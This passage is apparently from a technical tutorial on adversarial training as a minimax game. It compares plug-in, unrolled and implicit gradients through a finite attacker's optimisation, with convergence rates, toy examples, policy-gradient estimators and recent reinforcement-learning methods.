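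D_N converges when the attacker runs gradient ascent on a μ-strongly concave J with step size η at most 1/L22. With κ = 1 − ημ, the plug-in error falls as κᴺ, the unrolled error as N·κ^(2N) and the implicit error as κ^(2N).

Their printed bound on the error in D_N omits a term, κᴺ times the initial error in D. Without this term, the bound is proportional to how fast the second derivatives of J change, so it would be zero for the quadratic example, where D_N is in fact (1−η)ᴺ away from its limit. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) includes the term. Adding it doesn't change the rates.

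The error in D_N can also grow before it shrinks. Scieur, Gidel and Bertrand (2022) named this effect in *The Curse of Unrolling*. In the bound of Mehmood and colleagues, one term is proportional to N·κ^(N−1), which for κ = 0.9 almost quadruples by the ninth step. The early steps cause this growth because they use second derivatives taken far from the maximum. Mehmood and colleagues recommend differentiating only the last K steps, which also saves memory. In the quadratic example, the error is then (1−η)^(N+K). A warm start has a similar effect because the differentiation leaves out the steps of earlier rounds. The problem is milder in a zero-sum game because D_N multiplies ∇_φJ, which shrinks as the attacker improves.

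With noisy attacker gradients and a constant step size η, Ablin and colleagues find that the plug-in error levels off at a value proportional to √η, and the other two errors at values proportional to η. If the step size shrinks as N^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the plug-in error falls as N^(−α/2) and the others as N^(−α). These results also require the noise in the second derivatives to be bounded.

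The results above apply when both players share one objective. If the attacker maximises some other function K, the unrolled and implicit errors are only of order d. In the first section's example, K = θφ − φ² and the true gradient at θ = 1 is 0.75. After three attacker steps of size 0.25, the unrolled gradient is 0.68 and the plug-in gradient is 0.44. With more steps the plug-in gradient approaches only 0.5, so a longer attacker run cannot replace unrolling here.

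### Accuracy for the same computation

Unrolling requires a backward pass through the attacker's whole run. According to Ablin and colleagues, the run and backward pass together take c times as much computation as the run alone, with c typically between 2 and 3. With the same computation, the plug-in method could run the attacker for cN steps and reach an error of order κ^(cN), which is at least as good as unrolling's κ^(2N) when c is 2 or more. They therefore recommend the plug-in gradient when the attacker converges at a linear rate.

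An experiment on averaging probability distributions supports this. The unrolled gradient was more accurate for a given number of inner steps, but the plug-in gradient reached its final accuracy in less running time. Ablin and colleagues left the implicit gradient out of this comparison because it was numerically unstable and required too much computation. Solving the implicit gradient's linear system directly takes on the order of m³ operations for m attack parameters, which is worthwhile only if the attacker's run takes many more operations than that.

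The advice reverses for an attacker that converges slowly. With α = 0.8 and all constants equal to 1, reaching a gradient error of 0.01 takes 100,000 steps with the plug-in gradient and about 300 with the unrolled one. A flat maximum has a similar effect. For a fourth-power loss, which is much flatter than a quadratic near its maximum, the plug-in error falls as N^(−3/2) and the unrolled error as N⁻³. Doubling or tripling N can't make up for differences this large. But if the defender's own gradient is noisy, there is little point in reducing the attacker's contribution to the error far below that noise.

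### The finite attacker as the opponent

The unrolled gradient is an approximation only if the target is ∇V. Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, choose a different target. Finding the worst attack is NP-hard in general, so no real attacker can be sure of finding it. They let the defender minimise

V_N(θ) = J(θ, A(θ)),

where A is the algorithm that the attacker will run, for example N steps of gradient ascent from a given start. The unrolled gradient is the exact gradient of V_N, whether or not the attacker has come anywhere near a maximum. The attacker may also have several algorithms with random starts and use whichever does the most harm. V_N is then the average, over the random starts, of the largest cost.

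The theory assumes that J is bounded and Lipschitz, with Lipschitz first and second derivatives. The attack A(θ) and its derivative must also be Lipschitz in θ, but the theory does not require concavity or the PL condition. Fiez and colleagues prove that gradient ascent meets the requirement on A, with constants that depend on the shape of J. In the table, L bounds how fast the gradient of J changes, and M bounds how fast its second derivatives change.

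| J as a function of φ | Lipschitz constant of the attack | Lipschitz constant of its derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Any shape | (1 + ηL)ᴺ | 4(M/L)(1 + ηL)^(2N) |
| Concave | ηLN | (M/L)(1 + ηLN)³ |
| Strongly concave | L/μ | 4(M/L)(L/μ)³ |

With several algorithms, V_N is weakly convex but can have kinks where two of them tie. Stochastic gradient descent takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds to find a point where the gradient of the Moreau envelope has norm below ε. If the algorithms are deterministic, a more elaborate method needs on the order of ε⁻³ gradients, or ε⁻² if we ignore logarithms and the number of algorithms.

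These rates omit the dependence on N. When J can have any shape, the bound on the number of rounds for stochastic gradient descent grows as (1 + ηL)^(4N). With ηL = 0.1 and N = 40, this factor is about four million. Fiez and colleagues expect such growth to be rare in practice. On a digit classifier, the length of the unrolled gradient did not grow exponentially as they increased N from 20 to 100.

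Since V_N is a fixed function and the method makes almost steady progress on it, the defender cannot cycle as the leaning robot did in the previous section. V_N is fixed only if the attacker restarts from the same distribution in every round. With a warm start, as in RARL, the attacker's starting point depends on earlier values of θ, so the function the defender descends keeps changing.

The theory also excludes attackers that project onto a budget. Let J = θφ with φ between 0 and 1, and let the attacker take one projected step of size η from φ = 0. After the step, J is ηθ² for θ between 0 and 1/η and θ beyond that, so its slope drops from 2 to 1 at θ = 1/η. Standard attacks on images use projection, and Fiez and colleagues had to remove it in their experiments.

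One of those experiments uses a two-parameter model of a *generative adversarial network*, where a generator learns to imitate data and a discriminator learns to detect the imitations. The generator, in the defender's role, should end at θ = 0, but ordinary alternating updates circle this point. When the discriminator restarted near zero and took ten steps per round, the generator converged with either gradient, but faster with the unrolled one.

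In the longer 2021 version of the paper, Fiez and colleagues add a less favourable case, drawing the discriminator's starting point from between −0.5 and 1. Both gradients brought the generator to zero with 1,000 steps but not with 100, where the unrolled gradient came closer. A first-order calculation explains this. Near zero, the objective is θφ/2 plus a constant, and the discriminator's average starting point is 0.25. With 100 steps of size 0.01, the generator therefore settles near −0.25 with the unrolled gradient and near −0.5 with the plug-in gradient. With 1,000 steps, both offsets are ten times smaller.

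Fiez and colleagues also trained digit classifiers against ten steps of gradient ascent. Over five runs, the classifiers trained with the unrolled gradient were more accurate under attack than those trained with the plug-in gradient. But both methods used the same number of attacker steps, and Fiez and colleagues estimate that unrolling doubles the computation per update, so a fairer comparison would have given the plug-in attacker about twenty steps.

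### Protection against a longer attack

V_N never exceeds V, so a low V_N does not rule out a high worst-case cost. Minimising V_N can even favour a defence that only slows the attacker down. Suppose that a defence has a worst-case cost of v, that the attacker does no harm at its starting point, and that the cost is quadratic in φ with curvature s. After N steps of size η the attacker has inflicted

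v(1 − (1 − ηs)^(2N)).

Suppose the first defence has v = 1 and s = 1, and the second has v = 2 and s = 0.1. With η = 0.5, three attacker steps cause harm of 0.98 under the first defence and 0.53 under the second, so a defender that minimises V₃ picks the second. From the seventh step on, the second defence allows more harm than the first, and that harm approaches 2. The unrolled gradient is the exact gradient of V₃, but V₃ excludes all harm after the third step.

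If the defender knows the attacker's budget, V_N is the right objective. Fiez and colleagues take this view, saying that in adversarial training the attacker's power essentially determines N. Their classifiers, trained against ten-step attacks, kept their advantage over the baselines under attacks of up to 40 steps with the same step size. In the 2022 version, they claim robustness only against other attacks "of similar computational power". Without projection, a longer attack can also change the image more, so these tests don't separate the effect of better optimisation from that of a larger change to the image.

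A guarantee against an attacker with unlimited steps needs a bound on how much more the attacker could gain by running longer. PL provides that bound, but it also makes the plug-in gradient accurate. So Fiez and colleagues avoid assuming PL only by giving up any guarantee about the worst-case value V.

### Unrolling a policy-gradient attacker

In reinforcement learning, the second derivatives in the recursion for D_N have to come from sampled runs. For a run with total cost C, let s_θ and s_φ be the gradients of the log-probability of each player's actions, summed over the run. Then

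∇_φJ = E[C·s_φ],

∇²_φθJ = E[C·s_φ s_θᵀ],

∇²_φφJ = E[C(s_φ s_φᵀ + ∇_φs_φ)].

The second of these is easy to omit by mistake. A standard program estimates the attacker's gradient by averaging C·s_φ over stored runs. θ affects how likely each run was but does not appear in the average, so automatic differentiation returns D_N = 0, and the supposedly unrolled gradient is then the plug-in gradient. To avoid this, the program has to include the factor s_θ explicitly.

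Estimates of the second derivatives are also noisier. Over a run of H time steps, the typical length of s_θ or s_φ grows roughly as √H. Without a baseline, a single-run estimate of the first derivative therefore grows as √H, and a single-run estimate of the cross-derivative grows as H. For H = 1,000, these factors are about 32 and 1,000, respectively. Subtracting a baseline from C reduces both estimates but does not remove the difference between them.

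Even if D_N is exact, sampling the last factor, ∇_φJ(θ, φ_N), adds noise that the plug-in gradient does not have. The theory of Ablin and colleagues assumes this factor is exact. In the noisy quadratic example from the section on federated learning, the plug-in gradient had a root-mean-square error of 0.31 after three steps with four runs each. If the last factor also comes from four runs, the unrolled gradient has an error of 0.44. Its average, 0.984, is still much closer to the true gradient than the plug-in average of 0.875. With 100 runs for the last factor, the unrolled gradient's error falls to 0.10. A defender that unrolls should therefore use many of its runs to estimate the attacker's final gradient.

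Memory grows in proportion to N, because the backward pass needs every intermediate attack and the runs collected at each step. Twenty copies of a robot policy with 100,000 weights take only about 8 megabytes, but each copy of a language model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

### Response-aware gradients in recent reinforcement learning

The simplest unrolled method in reinforcement learning is *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), in which a player differentiates through one of its opponent's gradient steps. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes LOLA as the one-step version of the leader's full gradient, which Stackelberg actor-critic methods compute by implicit differentiation.

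One unrolled step is enough to stop the leaning robot of the previous section from cycling. In that example, J = θφ, so after one attacker step the plug-in gradient is φ + ηθ and the unrolled gradient is φ + 2ηθ. With both step sizes still at 0.1, the unrolled updates shrink the swings by about 0.5% per round, so the swings halve in about 140 rounds.

*Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the implicit gradient to robot design. The leader edits the robot's body and the follower learns to control it. Because the edits are discrete, the method estimates the cross-derivative from log-probabilities. It also limits the size of each update, as PPO does. It outperformed earlier methods by 21% on average and by 32% on complex three-dimensional tasks.

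The game is cooperative, but the result is relevant to an attacker stopped before it finishes training. The leader's objective is the controller's reward plus design costs that the controller cannot affect. The response term is therefore zero for a fully trained controller, by the same argument as in Danskin's theorem. In theory, the term can help only by correcting for a controller that is still adapting. The reported gains don't show whether extra controller updates with the same amount of computation would have done as well as the response term.

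Other recent methods avoid second derivatives. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the follower faster than the leader and holds it fixed during the leader's update. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) also freezes its adversary during the model's update, and gives the adversary a higher learning rate to keep it close to its optimum.

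When the two players have different objectives, a faster follower is not enough, and several methods use a penalty instead. *BRIDGE* (2026), which trains language-model agents to search for information, calls the inverse matrix and the cross-derivative infeasible to compute for large networks. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach. In the notation used here, the defender trains one attacker to maximise K, reaching φ*, and a second to maximise K + J/γ, reaching φ_γ. It then uses

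∇_θJ(θ, φ_γ) + γ(∇_θK(θ, φ_γ) − ∇_θK(θ, φ*)).

For K = θφ − φ² and γ = 10, this gives 0.762 at θ = 1, compared with the true 0.75 and the plug-in limit of 0.5. A larger γ reduces the bias but magnifies any error remaining in the two attacks.

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) points out that, in constrained problems, an implicit gradient may not exist when the follower has several best responses or when the set of binding constraints changes. Unrolling still gives a derivative, but it is specific to the algorithm the follower ran.

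No published experiment in robust reinforcement learning seems to compare plug-in and unrolled gradients at equal compute. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) measures the angle between the leader's estimated gradient and an oracle's, which such an experiment would also need to do. A fair test would also give the plug-in attacker two or three times as many steps as the unrolled one, include every simulated run used for the second derivatives in the compute total, and attack both trained defenders for far longer than either attacker ran during training.
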